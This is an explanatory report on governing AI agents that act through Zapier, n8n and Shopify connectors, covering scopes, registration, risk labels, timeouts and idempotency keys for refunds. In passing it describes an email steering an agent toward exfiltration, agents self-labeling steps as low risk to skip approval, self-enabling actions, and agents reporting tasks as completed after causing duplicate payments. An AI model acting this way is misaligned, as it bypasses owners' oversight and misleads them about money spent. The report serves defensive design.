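# AI Agents That Act Through Zapier, Shopify, n8n and Other Third-Party Connectors: Permissions, Risks and Governance

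## What agents, access tokens and workflow platforms are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next actions towards a goal and calls other software to carry them out. A chatbot can draft a reply to a customer who wants a refund, but an agent with access to the shop's systems can issue the refund. The agent gets that access through connectors, which are stored, named links to outside services such as an online store or a mailbox. A dispatch is one request that the agent sends through a connector for the service to act on.

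A wrong dispatch can send money to the wrong person, which is more serious than the time a reader loses to a chatbot's wrong answer. So it matters a lot who may permit a dispatch and which software can block it.

A hypothetical small shop has a Shopify store, a Zapier account and its own n8n server. The owner tells the shop's agent to process the week's refund requests, and allows refunds of up to $100 each and $500 a day in total. Six $90 refunds in one day would each be within the per-refund limit, but their $540 total would exceed the daily limit.

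### The three services

Shopify runs online stores. A merchant lists products there, buyers order and pay, and the merchant ships the goods and handles returns. Software developers and merchants can also write apps that work on a store's data. These apps use one interface to read and change products, orders, customers and inventory and to issue refunds, another to handle browsing and carts for buyers, and a third to let buyers look up their own orders. Even if a refund passes through the shop's other two services, it ends as a change to an order in Shopify.

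Zapier moves data between other companies' services. Its basic product is the Zap, a preset workflow in which an event in one app triggers an action in another. Zapier's *Learn key concepts in Zap workflows* gives the example of sending a text message for every incoming email. The user decides which data from one step fills which field in the next, and Zapier handles the sign-ins. An agent can also use the same actions one at a time, without a Zap. It picks an action and fills in the details from the conversation, then Zapier runs the action and returns the result. Each successful call counts as two "tasks", the unit Zapier uses to measure usage on its plans. Zapier also sells its own agents. The AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents*, an entry in a public catalogue of agent products, describes them as running in the background once a user has configured them and returning to the user when they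 encounter an error or ambiguity. The entry reports finding no published safety evaluations or outside tests of the product.

n8n does a similar job. The user places nodes on a canvas, each node being one step, and connects them into a workflow. n8n describes its product as "fair-code", a type of licence under which anyone may read and run the source code but the owner restricts some commercial uses. For the shop, the difference from Zapier that matters is where the thing runs. Zapier runs on Zapier's machines. n8n comes either as a cloud service or as software that customers install on a server they control, and the shop has chosen its own server. Updates, backups and the safekeeping of stored passwords are therefore the shop's job. So is the choice of add-ons: n8n's *Key concept glossary* lists "community nodes", which other users build and share, and which an n8n owner can install to reach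 services that n8n itself doesn't cover.

Zapier and n8n are workflow platforms, which pass data and commands between other services in preset steps. Shopify stores a merchant's orders.

### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model produces text. It can't open a network connection or log in to anything. To let it act, a developer writes an ordinary program around it, called the host, and gives the host tools, which are functions the host can run.

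*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a survey of how agents get permission to act, describes the tool-calling cycle. The host shows the model the definitions of the available tools, and the model emits a structured call. The host executes the call, and the result goes back into the model's input, where it may affect what the model does next.

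In the shop, one definition might describe a tool named "create refund", with a sentence on its purpose and fields for the order number and the amount. The model receives this definition together with the owner's instruction and a customer's request. It then outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that gives the tool's name, the order number (1042) and the amount ($38). No money has moved yet. The host checks that the fields have the right form and runs the function, which sends a request to Shopify. Shopify's reply becomes new input for the model, which produces either another tool call or a closing message to the owner.

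The gap between the call and its execution makes governance possible. A model's choice of tool can vary between runs and with the wording of a customer's email, but the host is conventional code, so a developer can add a fixed check, such as refusing any amount above $100, and test that it holds. In the survey's phrase, "the model proposes", and the rest of the system still has to establish who is making the request, decide whether the action is permissible, enforce the decision and keep a record. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's output as only one input to the decision about permission. They also apply this to tools that only read data. A request for a customer's address changes nothing in the store, but it can still put the address where it doesn't belong.

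### What a request to a service contains

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs, and the form each request must take. Shopify's *Create a refund for an item in an order* describes one such request. The program sends a message to a web address specific to the store, with a secret string that identifies the sender and a body that names the order, the item and the quantity. The message also includes an idempotency key, a unique label that lets Shopify recognise a repeated request and act only once. Shopify replies with the refund's identifier, the total refunded and a list of errors.

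In one of Shopify's sample refunds, the request names an item but no payment to reverse. The reply contains a refund identifier, an empty list of errors and a total of 0.0 Canadian dollars. These are only sample data, but an agent that took the empty error list in such a reply as proof of payment would wrongly tell the customer that her money was on its way.

An API responds only when a program sends it a request. With a webhook, the service sends a message to an address the user has chosen whenever a certain event occurs. Shopify's *About webhooks* gives the example of an app that subscribes to the creation of new orders and provides an address. When a buyer places an order, Shopify sends the order's data to that address, so the app does not have to keep checking for new orders.

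One service can also use a webhook to start work in another. n8n's *Webhook* node gives a workflow its own address, and data sent there can start the workflow. The shop could have Shopify start an n8n workflow for every new order, and the agent could start a workflow by sending a message to its address.

Shopify doesn't guarantee that webhook messages will arrive, or that they will arrive in the order of the events, and it tells developers to watch for duplicates. It also advises them to fetch data from the API periodically and compare it with what the webhooks delivered. These checks are routine upkeep for a workflow that writes to a spreadsheet, but they matter more for one that pays refunds, where a duplicate message could trigger a second payment.

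### Tokens, scopes and the shop's two limits

The secret string in the refund request is an access token, which lets its holder use a service on someone's behalf. Tokens are used for authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorization, which determines what that party may do. Shopify uses the same token for both. The token identifies the app, and its scopes, the operations it permits, determine what the app can read or change. Shopify checks the scopes on every request.

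A request can pass the first check, because it comes from the app it claims to come from, and still fail the second, because it asks for something that app isn't allowed to do. When a request passes both, Shopify has established only that the merchant once granted this app this kind of access. The token doesn't record whether the owner wanted this refund, for this customer, today.

Tokens last for different lengths of time. Shopify's *Access tokens* describes one kind that expires after an hour, which limits how long a thief could use a stolen copy. The app uses a second credential to get a replacement. Another kind has no expiry and works until the merchant uninstalls the app or someone revokes the app's secret. Shopify is phasing out this kind for public apps, and from April 1, 2027 it will reject requests to the main store API from public apps that still use one. The rule exempts custom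 apps and apps that merchants create for themselves. A small shop that sets up its own app for its own agent could well be exempt and keep using a token that never expires.

A scope can allow more than an app needs. To create a refund, an app needs the write_orders scope, according to Shopify's *refundCreate mutation*. Shopify's published list of scopes shows that write_orders gives read and write access to orders, their payment transactions, fulfilments (the records of what has shipped) and abandoned checkouts. It covers only orders from the last 60 days unless the app has a further scope for older ones. So the shop can't let its agent issue refunds without also letting it read recent orders and change them in other ways.

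The entry for write_orders also lists only kinds of record and a window of time, not amounts of money. The scope therefore allows a $2,000 refund as well as a $20 one, and it doesn't limit how many refunds the agent makes in a day. It can't express the owner's $100 and $500 limits, which apply to amounts and running totals. Other software has to enforce those limits by checking the agent's requests as they pass through it.

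If a token lacks the scope for a request, Shopify refuses the request. Shopify's *Manage access scopes* explains that the refusal arrives with status code 200, which web servers normally use for success, along with an empty result and ACCESS_DENIED further down in the message. A host that checks only the status code will treat the refusal as a completed request.

### A common format for tools, and how many tools there are

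Until recently, a developer who wanted an agent to use Shopify, a calendar and a mailbox had to write the tools for each of them. That changed with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released as open source in November 2024. In *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, Olvera (2025) quotes Samuel Colvin, a maintainer of MCP's Python code, who recalls having to build all of an agent's tools from scratch every time.

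MCP standardizes how a client inside an agent's host communicates with a server, a program that offers tools. It defines how the server lists and describes its tools, how the client calls one and how the server returns the result. Zapier and n8n both provide MCP servers, so the shop's agent can use either without new code for each. MCP was originally meant to let Claude's desktop app reach local files and simple tools, and Olvera reports that its authentication system was added only later. MCP also doesn't set the shop's refund limits, so a server can describe a refund tool correctly and still accept $2,000 in the amount field.

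Zapier says its catalogue has more than 9,000 apps and 40,000 actions, all available to agents through its MCP server, but these figures don't measure use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) looks beyond any one company's catalogue and counts 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, on 19,388 MCP servers. Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, started with 73,338 candidate servers, mostly from the code-sharing site GitHub. Stein then removed duplicates, projects that no user had starred, and entries that weren't servers or didn't describe their tools clearly.

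Stein then used a language model to sort the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending a payment. Human experts who checked samples agreed with the model 81% of the time. Action tools made up 36% of the available tools, and their share of use rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months.

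That rise is the most quoted part of the study, but "use" here means downloads of software packages, which Stein could match to only 3,854 of the servers. A download shows that someone installed a server, perhaps to try it out, but not that an agent ever called its tools. About 90% of the downloads were for software development, and about 1% were for office and administrative work, which is closer to what the shop does. The data also leave out remote servers and the ready-made connectors inside chat products, because nobody has to download them, so the shop's link to Zapier isn't counted. The study is therefore decent evidence that programmers have moved from agents that look things up to agents that change things, but it offers very little evidence of how many agents now issue refunds.

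## What a registered connector is

A connector holds the address and credential the host needs to send a request, such as a refund, to a service. It is registered once someone with authority over the account has added it to the list of connectors the host may use, before any request goes through it. A complete entry has a name, the kind of service, an address, a credential, the allowed operations, an owner, and an on/off setting.

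### The parts of the record

Commercial products usually present a connector as a page of settings. SCBE-AETHERMOORE, a small one-person project run by Issac Davis, publishes the record itself, so its parts are easy to see. It isn't evidence of how larger products store theirs. Davis (2026), in *Connector Onboarding (Zapier / n8n / Shopify)*, a page from February of that year, gives several examples. The one for an n8n workflow, slightly shortened, contains these fields:

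| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| name | n8n-store-ops | a label for people to recognise |
| kind | n8n | the type of service |
| endpoint_url | a webhook address on the user's n8n server | where requests go |
| auth_type | header | how the credential travels |
| auth_token | a secret string | the credential |
| enabled | true | the on/off setting |

The project supports ten kinds of connector, including Zapier, Shopify, Slack and a generic webhook. After registering a connector, the user binds it to a goal, and the agent then sends its steps towards that goal through the connector.

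The record lacks two parts of a complete entry, an owner field and a list of permitted operations. Without an owner field, it doesn't show who may change or delete the connector, although the sample request does include a user's name. One of the Shopify examples is called "shopify-admin-read", but the name doesn't restrict the connector to reading, and Shopify will accept any operation the token's scopes allow. Davis also lists an optional mode called shopify_graphql_read but doesn't explain what it would refuse.

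The n8n connector's operations depend on the workflow it connects to. If someone later adds a refund step to that workflow, the agent will be able to pay refunds through the connector, but the connector's record will not change.

### Tools, MCP servers, keys and browser sessions

One connector can supply many tools. If the tools come from an MCP server, the connector is the host's stored link to that server. Connectors can also work without MCP. Replit, a platform for building software with AI, lets customers add either an MCP server or a custom connector that calls a service's API directly.

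An API key is only the credential. If the owner pasted a Shopify token into the agent's instructions, the agent could issue refunds, but the shop would have no entry showing where the agent uses the token and no way to turn off the agent's access except by revoking the token. For programs that can't sign in the usual way, Zapier issues a "connection token", which is close to a bare API key. It gives access to one MCP server, and Zapier warns that anyone who holds it can run that server's tools and read the data they return.

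An agent using a logged-in browser session clicks through the Shopify admin in a window where the owner has already signed in, so it can do whatever the owner can do on those pages. Shopify has no separate credential to revoke for the agent, and a governance layer that checks requests sent through connectors can't check the agent's actions. OpenAI offers a related feature called site tools, which lets ChatGPT use actions that an open webpage provides. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes site tools as separate from plugins.

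Product names for connectors have changed often enough to cause confusion. OpenAI first called its links to other services connectors and then renamed them apps. Composio's *What are Connectors in ChatGPT and how do you use them?* says that OpenAI moved the app directory into a new plugin directory on July 9, 2026. An app now connects ChatGPT to one service, such as Slack. A plugin is a package that can contain apps, written instructions called skills, or both. The app therefore corresponds to what this report calls a connector, though Zapier's *ChatGPT connectors* uses "connector" and "plugin" interchangeably, and many users probably do too.

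### Four ways to connect the shop

Shopify makes its own apps for ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. Shopifreaks' *Shopify launches ChatGPT and Claude connector apps* (2026) reported the launch of the first two in May 2026. The merchant installs the app from inside the AI tool, signs in to Shopify, and reviews and approves the level of access. Shopify then limits the tool to actions that both the approved access and the user's own permissions allow, so a staff member who can't edit products can't get the tool to edit them. Each app links to one store at a time, so an entry for it in the shop's list would mean that the AI tool it names is connected to that shop.

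A connector to Zapier has two layers. The agent's client connects to an MCP server on the shop's Zapier account. Zapier then reaches each app through an app connection, the sign-in that the owner set up earlier, perhaps for an ordinary Zap. Zapier keeps the apps' credentials, so a leak on the agent's side wouldn't expose the shop's Shopify token. But the host's list shows a single entry, "Zapier", so the owner has to check the Zapier account to see which apps and actions it covers. Several clients can share one server, and they all get the same apps and actions.

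The n8n webhook is narrower because its address starts only one workflow. The shop wrote that workflow and can put checks inside it. The shop also has to keep the secret safe and document what the workflow does, since the connector's record won't show it.

The fourth way is to pick a ready-made connector from a directory. In ChatGPT's plugin directory, a user installs a plugin and then signs in to an account if an app requires it. Installing a plugin gives no access beyond what the service itself has granted. Some plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which means OpenAI has reviewed them for quality, reliability and usefulness. These criteria don't include security, and OpenAI says the badge doesn't replace an organisation's own privacy, security or vendor review. OpenAI doesn't verify custom apps, which customers add themselves.

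Claude has a Shopify connector too. PromptArmor's *Shopify Connector Risk*, a page from a security company, lists Shopify as the connector's author and its permissions as read and write. The connector's description mentions adding products, adjusting inventory, creating discount codes and browsing recent orders. It doesn't mention refunds, so a shop owner would have to check the connector's list of tools before relying on it for refunds.

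A connector listed in a directory isn't registered, because nobody at the shop has decided whether to allow it. Defaults can make the two hard to tell apart. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that apps in ChatGPT Business workspaces are on unless an administrator turns them off. New Enterprise workspaces start with a selected set. A member of a Business workspace may therefore find apps that no colleague chose, although many still need a sign-in before they can reach any data.

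### From proposal to removal

In a small shop, the owner can propose, review and approve a connector in five minutes. Larger companies divide the work. In Slack, an app that needs approval goes to a page of pending requests. Slack's *Admin approval* says this page shows the administrator every scope the app asks for and the MCP servers it connects to, each of which the administrator can allow or deny separately. Zapier has a stricter default for Enterprise accounts created since October 5, 2026. Members can use only the apps that an administrator has put on an allowed list, and the administrator can also prohibit particular actions within an allowed app.

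After a company approves a connector internally, someone must still sign in to the outside service and consent before the connector has access, and that may be a different person. Some actions in ChatGPT's Outlook and Teams apps need a Microsoft administrator to grant permissions for the whole organisation. The ChatGPT administrator assembles the request, and the Microsoft administrator must accept all of it or cancel, because Microsoft's confirmation screen has no checkboxes for individual permissions. ChatGPT then marks each permission "Approved", which OpenAI defines as having been part of the last successful approval flow. The label can be out of date if the Microsoft administrator later revokes the grant, so only Microsoft's record shows whether the access still exists.

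A service can add operations long after the owner consented. For apps that offer the setting, ChatGPT administrators can choose in advance whether to enable all new actions, only those that read data, or none. The last option doesn't turn off existing actions. Shopify's direct apps prompt the merchant again if the AI tool requests more access, but the merchant can reduce that access only by uninstalling the app. It's therefore better to approve too little at first, because the tool can request more later.

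Connectors can also outlast the people who set them up. If an employee linked the company's store through a personal account, the link may stop working when that employee leaves, or it may keep working under the former employee's name. Zapier (2026), announcing new controls for large customers, promotes company-owned connections as a way to prevent broken workflows. Replit labels each connection as belonging to one member, the workspace or a single project, so a reviewer at least knows whom to ask.

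Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one, on a schedule or because the old one may have leaked. The work depends on where the credential is stored. Under the OAuth standard, the user signs in at the service, the service issues a token to the program, and the program refreshes the token by itself. Generating a new Zapier connection token immediately disables the old one, and every client that shared it stops working until someone updates its settings. Replit keeps credentials on its platform instead of inside each app, so an administrator can rotate one without changing any app's code. Davis's project lists calls to create, view and delete a connector but none to edit one, so changing a key apparently means deleting the connector, registering it again and rebinding it to its goals.

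Removing a connector is easy to get wrong because several other settings look like removal. In ChatGPT, an app's permission setting only controls when ChatGPT asks before using access the app already has. To remove that access, the user has to disconnect the app or an administrator has to disable it, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. Disabling an app can affect several plugins if they share it.

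Deleting a connector from the host's list can also leave its credential valid at the service. If the shop deletes a Shopify connector that used one of the non-expiring tokens, anyone with a copy of the token can keep using it until the owner ends the access in Shopify too. Removing a connector doesn't undo actions already taken through it. OpenAI warns users of the plugin for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, that disconnecting it doesn't cancel a trade they have already submitted. Likewise, deleting the Shopify connector doesn't cancel a refund that Shopify has already accepted.

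### A webhook address with no credential

One of Davis's example connectors sends requests to a Zapier webhook with auth_type set to "none". The webhook's address contains account-specific codes, which are the only evidence the connector sends of where a request came from. Whether this connector is registered in any useful sense depends on whether one looks at the agent's side of the connection or Zapier's.

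At the shop's end, a registered connector is an entry in the host with a name and an address. The owner can delete the entry, and the governance layer can refuse dispatches to any address that isn't on the list. If a malicious email caused an agent to try sending customer data to a new address, that address would have no entry, so the layer could refuse the dispatch. This protection doesn't depend on a credential.

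The connector's entry has no effect at Zapier's end, so anyone who learns the address can start the workflow with a request that looks much like one from the shop's agent. Deleting the connector stops only the agent. Davis's software can sign its requests if the user sets a signing key, but this would help only if the workflow checks the signature and rejects requests without a valid one.

A secret webhook address is itself the credential. Zapier advises against putting connection tokens in a web address because addresses tend to end up in logs, command histories and configuration files, and a secret webhook address can end up in the same places. A shop that uses one should store it like a password and replace the hook if the address leaks. A record that gives auth_type as "none" might lead the next person to treat the address as harmless.

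### One connector or 10,000

Zapier's *How tools work*, last updated in December 2026, reports that the company's MCP server can reach more than 10,000 apps. Nobody at the shop has approved that many connections, and the agent can't use most of those apps because Zapier needs a working sign-in for each one that requires an account.

Suppose the owner has connected Shopify, Gmail and Google Sheets to Zapier. The host then holds one connector and one credential, which the owner can revoke in one step. The Zapier account holds three app connections, each with its own credential and permissions for that app. The other apps in Zapier's catalogue are available but not connected. A useful inventory lists the connector and all three app connections.

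A rule that allows dispatches to "Zapier" allows reading a spreadsheet, emailing every customer and changing orders, because all of these actions go through the same connector. To treat them differently, the governance layer needs information about which app and action each call will use. The number of apps the agent can reach can also grow without any change to Zapier's single entry in the host's list. If the owner connects a payroll app to Zapier for a Zap unrelated to the agent, the agent may be able to reach payroll too.

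### Actions that an agent enables for itself

A Zapier MCP server runs either in agentic mode, where the agent picks many of the actions, or in managed mode, where a person picks them. New servers start in agentic mode.

In agentic mode, setup begins when the owner signs in through OAuth to connect a client such as Claude. Zapier then looks up the apps that the owner has already connected, enables actions for them on the server and chooses a default connection for each app. Zapier calls this auto-provisioning. It excludes connections that another Zapier user has shared.

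The client receives a fixed set of what Zapier calls meta-tools, which manage and run actions of any kind, rather than a separate tool for each action. There were 14 meta-tools in September 2026 and 16 by December. One searches the catalogue for actions, another enables an action, a third runs actions that read data, and a fourth runs actions that change something. The client therefore uses the same tool to send an email as to update a customer record, and specifies the action in the call.

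Suppose the owner asks the agent to tell a customer that her refund is on its way, but the action for sending email isn't enabled yet. The agent searches for the action, enables it and runs it within the same request. It has to stop and ask for a sign-in only if the owner hasn't already connected an email account. The client asks the owner to approve the first Zapier tool run, but Zapier's quickstart guide notes that approving for the whole session avoids a prompt on every action. An owner who does this may see no prompt when the agent later enables another action.

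Some servers also let the agent write an action that doesn't exist yet. When no action in the catalogue fits, Zapier's write_code_action tool generates code for the app and runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with authenticated access to the app's API. Zapier is gradually extending the tool to more accounts. Enterprise administrators can block this code's requests for the whole account or for individual apps.

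Managed mode gives the client one dedicated tool per action. A person selects the actions on Zapier's website, and the agent can't add to them. The person can also lock a field to a fixed value, such as a particular Slack channel for all messages. A locked field holds only one value, so it can't set a range such as "any amount up to $100". A few clients that run without a conversation, such as OpenAI's API, start in managed mode. But the mode applies to the whole server, so if the owner adds one of these clients to a server already in agentic mode, the client will use agentic mode too.

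When an agent enables an action for itself, the owner has arguably already registered that action, along with the app's other actions, by connecting the app to Zapier and then connecting the agent. Enabling an action gives the agent no power that the app connection lacked. An administrator's restrictions on apps and actions still apply to the MCP server, and Zapier records each tool call in a history that the owner can read.

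That case shows that the owner agreed to the access, but not that anyone chose the action. A list of permitted operations limits an agent only if the agent can't extend it, and in agentic mode the agent adds to the list whenever it finds a use for a new operation. The list is still useful as a log of what the agent has enabled. The actions that Zapier enables at sign-in have a milder form of the same problem, since the owner may have connected Gmail years ago to save attachments, without thinking about letting software email customers.

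Zapier's rules are stricter for human helpers than for agents. A colleague with editor access to the owner's server can add a tool, but Zapier's *Server access* says that nobody can use it until the owner authenticates it. An agent doesn't need this separate consent because it works under the owner's sign-in, so Zapier treats its choice as the owner's. An action that an agent enables for itself is therefore available but not registered, under the definition at the start of this section.

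For an agent that issues refunds, the shop should use managed mode on a server that no other client shares. Blocking unwanted actions for the whole Zapier account would be a worse option because, according to Zapier's documentation from July 2026, such restrictions can't apply to MCP alone. An action the owner blocked for the agent would also stop working in the shop's Zaps. Managed mode is less convenient in one way, because an agent that needs an action nobody foresaw can't finish the job until the owner adds the tool by hand.

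## How a goal becomes a dispatch

Suppose the shop has registered a connector to an n8n workflow that pays refunds. A customer has returned a $42 scarf from order 1057, and the owner tells the agent to process the week's refund requests. Several programs handle that instruction before any refund is paid.

### One refund from start to finish

The host stores the owner's sentence as a goal and gives it an identifier. The model turns the goal into a plan: read the week's requests, compare each with the returns policy, refund those that qualify, and report back. When it gets to the scarf, it proposes a call to the refund tool for $42 on order 1057.

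The host checks this call against the shop's rules. If the call passes, the host looks up the connector, confirms that it is on, and reads its address and credential. It then puts the credential in a header, the part of a web request that carries information about the message, and sends the request. Because the host adds the credential, the model never needs access to it.

n8n checks the header and starts the workflow. The workflow reads the order from Shopify, confirms that the scarf came back, creates the refund, adds a row to the owner's spreadsheet and emails the customer. For these steps it uses credentials stored in n8n, not the one the host sent. Shopify records the refund, and the money reaches the customer's card, often days later. Meanwhile n8n's reply reaches the model through the host, and the model writes its report to the owner.

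The agent sent one request to n8n, which then sent the request that moved the money. The shop could instead have the agent run each step itself. Salesforce, which makes software for managing customers, describes this kind of refund as four actions: look up the order, check that it qualifies, start the refund, and update the customer's case. The agent gets a result after each action and stops if one fails. With this approach, the governance layer can check four requests instead of one.

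### What the request contains, and who labels its risk

*Connector Onboarding (Zapier / n8n / Shopify)* includes a sample payload, the data in the body of the request:

| Field | Sample value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| goal_id | abc123 | the goal that the step serves |
| channel | store_ops | the kind of work |
| priority | high | how urgent it is |
| step | name: collect_store_state; risk: low | the step and its risk label |
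| targets | the address of the store's admin pages | what the step acts on |
| metadata | owner: demo_user; a time | whose goal it is, and when |

The sample step only reads data. A refund would also need an order number, an amount and an idempotency key, and the sample has no fields for them. The shop could leave them out and let the workflow find the order, but then the governance layer would approve a refund request that doesn't include the amount.

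Davis's software holds steps labeled high-risk for a person's approval before dispatch. If the model writes the label, a high-risk step can skip that approval because the model labeled it "low". The model may misjudge the step, or a customer's email may influence both the action and the label. A signature on the request would show that nobody altered the label in transit, but not that the label was right.

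Davis's *SCBE IDE* (2026), a draft specification for a programming tool built on the same software, has the software compute each step's risk instead of accepting the agent's own rating. That's the right rule, but the computation needs testing too. The draft defines an "amplified" risk as the base risk divided by exp(d²), where d apparently measures how far an action drifts from normal. This formula lowers the risk as the drift grows, so a base risk of 0.72 with a d of 1 becomes about 0.26. This may just be a slip in a draft, but it would let the most abnormal actions through. A small shop can instead use a fixed list in which reading an order is low risk and paying a refund is high risk, regardless of the model's rating.

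### An accepted request isn't a finished job

n8n's webhook node has a setting for when it replies. With "Immediately", n8n returns only the message "Workflow got started", before the workflow has even read order 1057. The shop can make n8n wait for the last step instead, but the reply then contains that step's data. Here the last step is the email, so the agent might learn that the email went out and nothing about the amount refunded. The owner can see the data for each run in n8n's Executions tab, but the host doesn't receive it.

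n8n can return a success code without even starting the workflow. The webhook node has an "Only Run If" option, which checks a condition before the workflow starts. If a request doesn't meet the condition, n8n still returns code 200 but runs nothing. If n8n can't evaluate the condition, it logs a warning and lets the request through. Suppose a shop uses this option to block refunds above $100. A request for a $150 refund could return a success code even though no refund was issued. If an error in the condition kept n8n from evaluating it, the $150 refund could go through.

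Other platforms also separate starting a job from finishing it. Zapier's tool for running a workflow returns a trigger ID, which the agent must exchange for the run's own identifiers before it can fetch the output. Make, another workflow platform, stops waiting for a job after 25 or 40 seconds, depending on the connection. According to Make's *MCP server*, the job can continue for up to 40 minutes, and the timeout message contains an identifier for collecting the result later.

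Salesforce advises developers never to describe such a tool as one that "sends and confirms delivery", because the agent can confirm only that the other system accepted the message. The shop's agent should likewise report a refund as submitted until Shopify returns the refund's identifier and amount. Davis's draft makes that hard because it gives a dispatched step only two outcomes, done or dispatch failure, and a timeout fits neither.

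### A workflow can change after its approval

The owner looked at the workflow before approving its connector, but the connector's record doesn't show later edits. n8n says that in its first major version, saving an active workflow immediately changed the live one. n8n's *Save and publish workflows* describes the newer system, in which edits stay in a draft until someone publishes them. This prevents accidents with half-finished edits, but it doesn't notify the agent's host when a colleague publishes a version without the check on returned items.

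The colleague could also be an agent. From version 2.13.0, n8n lets agents connected through MCP build and edit workflows as well as run them, although the owner has to enable each workflow individually. If the shop put its $100 limit inside the refund workflow, an agent with editing access might be able to remove the limit. The refund agent should therefore have permission only to run the workflow. The shop should also record which published version the owner reviewed, and stop dispatches to the connector when the published version changes.

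### Agents inside workflows, and agents that events start

So far the agent has called the workflow from outside. n8n also has an AI agent node, which runs a model as a step inside a workflow. The workflow might start every night, collect new refund requests and use the model to decide which ones to pay. The model's decisions would go straight to the refund step and bypass any governance layer in the shop's host, so the shop would need its $100 check inside the workflow, between the model and the refund step.

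An outside event can also start the agent. For example, when a customer submits a return form, a webhook sends it to the host, which starts the agent with the form as its input. The goal comes from a standing instruction, perhaps months old, rather than a new request from the owner. Because nobody is waiting for the answer, an odd one may go unnoticed.

A duplicate webhook message would start two agents on the same return. In *Idempotency key for store credit update APIs*, a thread on Shopify's developer forum, one poster describes an automated flow that ran twice for a single event and gave a customer double the store credit. The poster says Shopify support confirmed the fault. This is one person's report, but it shows that an action can happen twice without any agent retrying it.

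### A timeout after eight seconds

Davis's connectors wait eight seconds for a reply by default. Suppose the shop has set n8n to reply when the workflow finishes, which takes 11 seconds, and the workflow creates the refund after 10 seconds. The order came to $130, and the workflow refunds an amount instead of a named item, so nothing about the order blocks a second $42 refund.

At second 8 the host stops waiting and reports a timeout to the model. The agent checks order 1057, finds no refund, and sends the request again at second 9. At second 10 the original run pays $42. At second 17 the host times out again. The agent checks the order, finds one refund, and tells the owner that the refund went through. At second 19 the second run pays another $42. The customer receives $84 instead of $42, even though each refund was below the $100 limit and the agent checked the order before retrying.

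*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this kind of failure on nine models in a simulation of six services, including billing and email. Li made requests fail in various ways and counted their actual effects. When the action had already happened and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked first. When the original request was still in progress, as in the shop's case, they repeated it in 56%. Across the tests, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes where they had caused a duplicate. Li triggered the failures on purpose, so these figures show what agents do after a failure, not how often a shop would have one.

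Li proves that better checking can't fully solve this. After a timeout, an agent that finds no refund can't tell whether its request was lost or is still being processed. It has to retry at some point, because if the request was lost, the customer would otherwise never be paid. But if the original request is just slow and finishes after that point, both requests will refund the customer.

Waiting helps if the shop knows the longest time a run can take. When every delayed request in Li's simulation took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour did so in only 84%. The shop could raise its timeout to 30 seconds, since Davis's draft allows up to 60. That would prevent the failure above, but it wouldn't help on a day when n8n was badly overloaded.

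### Using the same key for every attempt

An idempotency key makes the retry safe whether the first request was lost or slow. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out when a retry is justified: either the service guarantees that a repeat with the same key has no further effect, or there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later. Finding no refund on the order isn't such proof. Applied to the scarf, their scoring gives these totals paid:

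| After the timeout | First request never ran | First request still running | Refund paid but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | $42 | $42 | $42 |
| Retry with a new key or none | $42 | $84 | $84 |
| Don't retry | $0 | $42 | $42 |

Shopify requires an idempotency key for refund requests from API version 2026-04. If a program repeats a request with the same key, Shopify returns the original result instead of paying again. Shopify's *Making idempotency mandatory for inventory adjustments and refund mutations* (2025) cites financial losses from duplicates as one reason for the rule.

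The shop can still pay twice under this rule if the n8n workflow generates a new key each time it runs, because Shopify treats requests with different keys as separate refunds. The host has to create the key before the first attempt, store it with the step and include it in every payload, and the workflow has to pass it to Shopify. This prevents the second refund, but the second run will still add another spreadsheet row and email the customer again unless the workflow checks for a repeated key at its start.

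The key should identify one approved return. In Salesforce's example, the refund action recognises repeats by order number, so if the customer later sent back a hat from order 1057, the action would report the scarf's earlier refund and not refund the hat. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent, the action, its data and a block of time. A retry in the next block would get a new key and wouldn't be recognised as a repeat. A random key that the host stores with the return avoids both problems. With that key, Shopify also reports a mismatch if the agent retries with $45 instead of $42.

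Models mostly use keys well when they have them. When Li let every write in the simulation accept a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates.

It's still safer for the host to attach the key. Liu and colleagues showed models a valid key and an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one a "Candidate recovery key", compared with 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models got all 40 right under either wording. The test covered only four software tasks, none of them a payment, but there's no good reason to let a refund depend on the wording of a label.

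A retry may not come from the model, because many software libraries repeat failed requests automatically. When Li added such retries, the share of episodes with exactly the right effects fell from 72% to 50%. Davis lists a retry policy as a further step for the connectors, but adding one before adding a key would make the scarf problem worse.

The shop should also test whether the key works. In *Idempotency directive not required or preventing duplicate inventoryAdjustQuantities requests*, another thread on Shopify's forum, a developer reports sending the same stock adjustment three times with one key under version 2026-04, and all three went through. Refunds may behave differently, and Shopify may have fixed the problem since. The shop can check in a few minutes by sending one refund twice with the same key to a test store.

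### What the shop can undo

Some effects are reversible. If the agent puts the wrong tag on a product, the owner can restore the old one, provided someone kept a record of it. A wrong stock count is also reversible, but only until a buyer orders an item that is out of stock.

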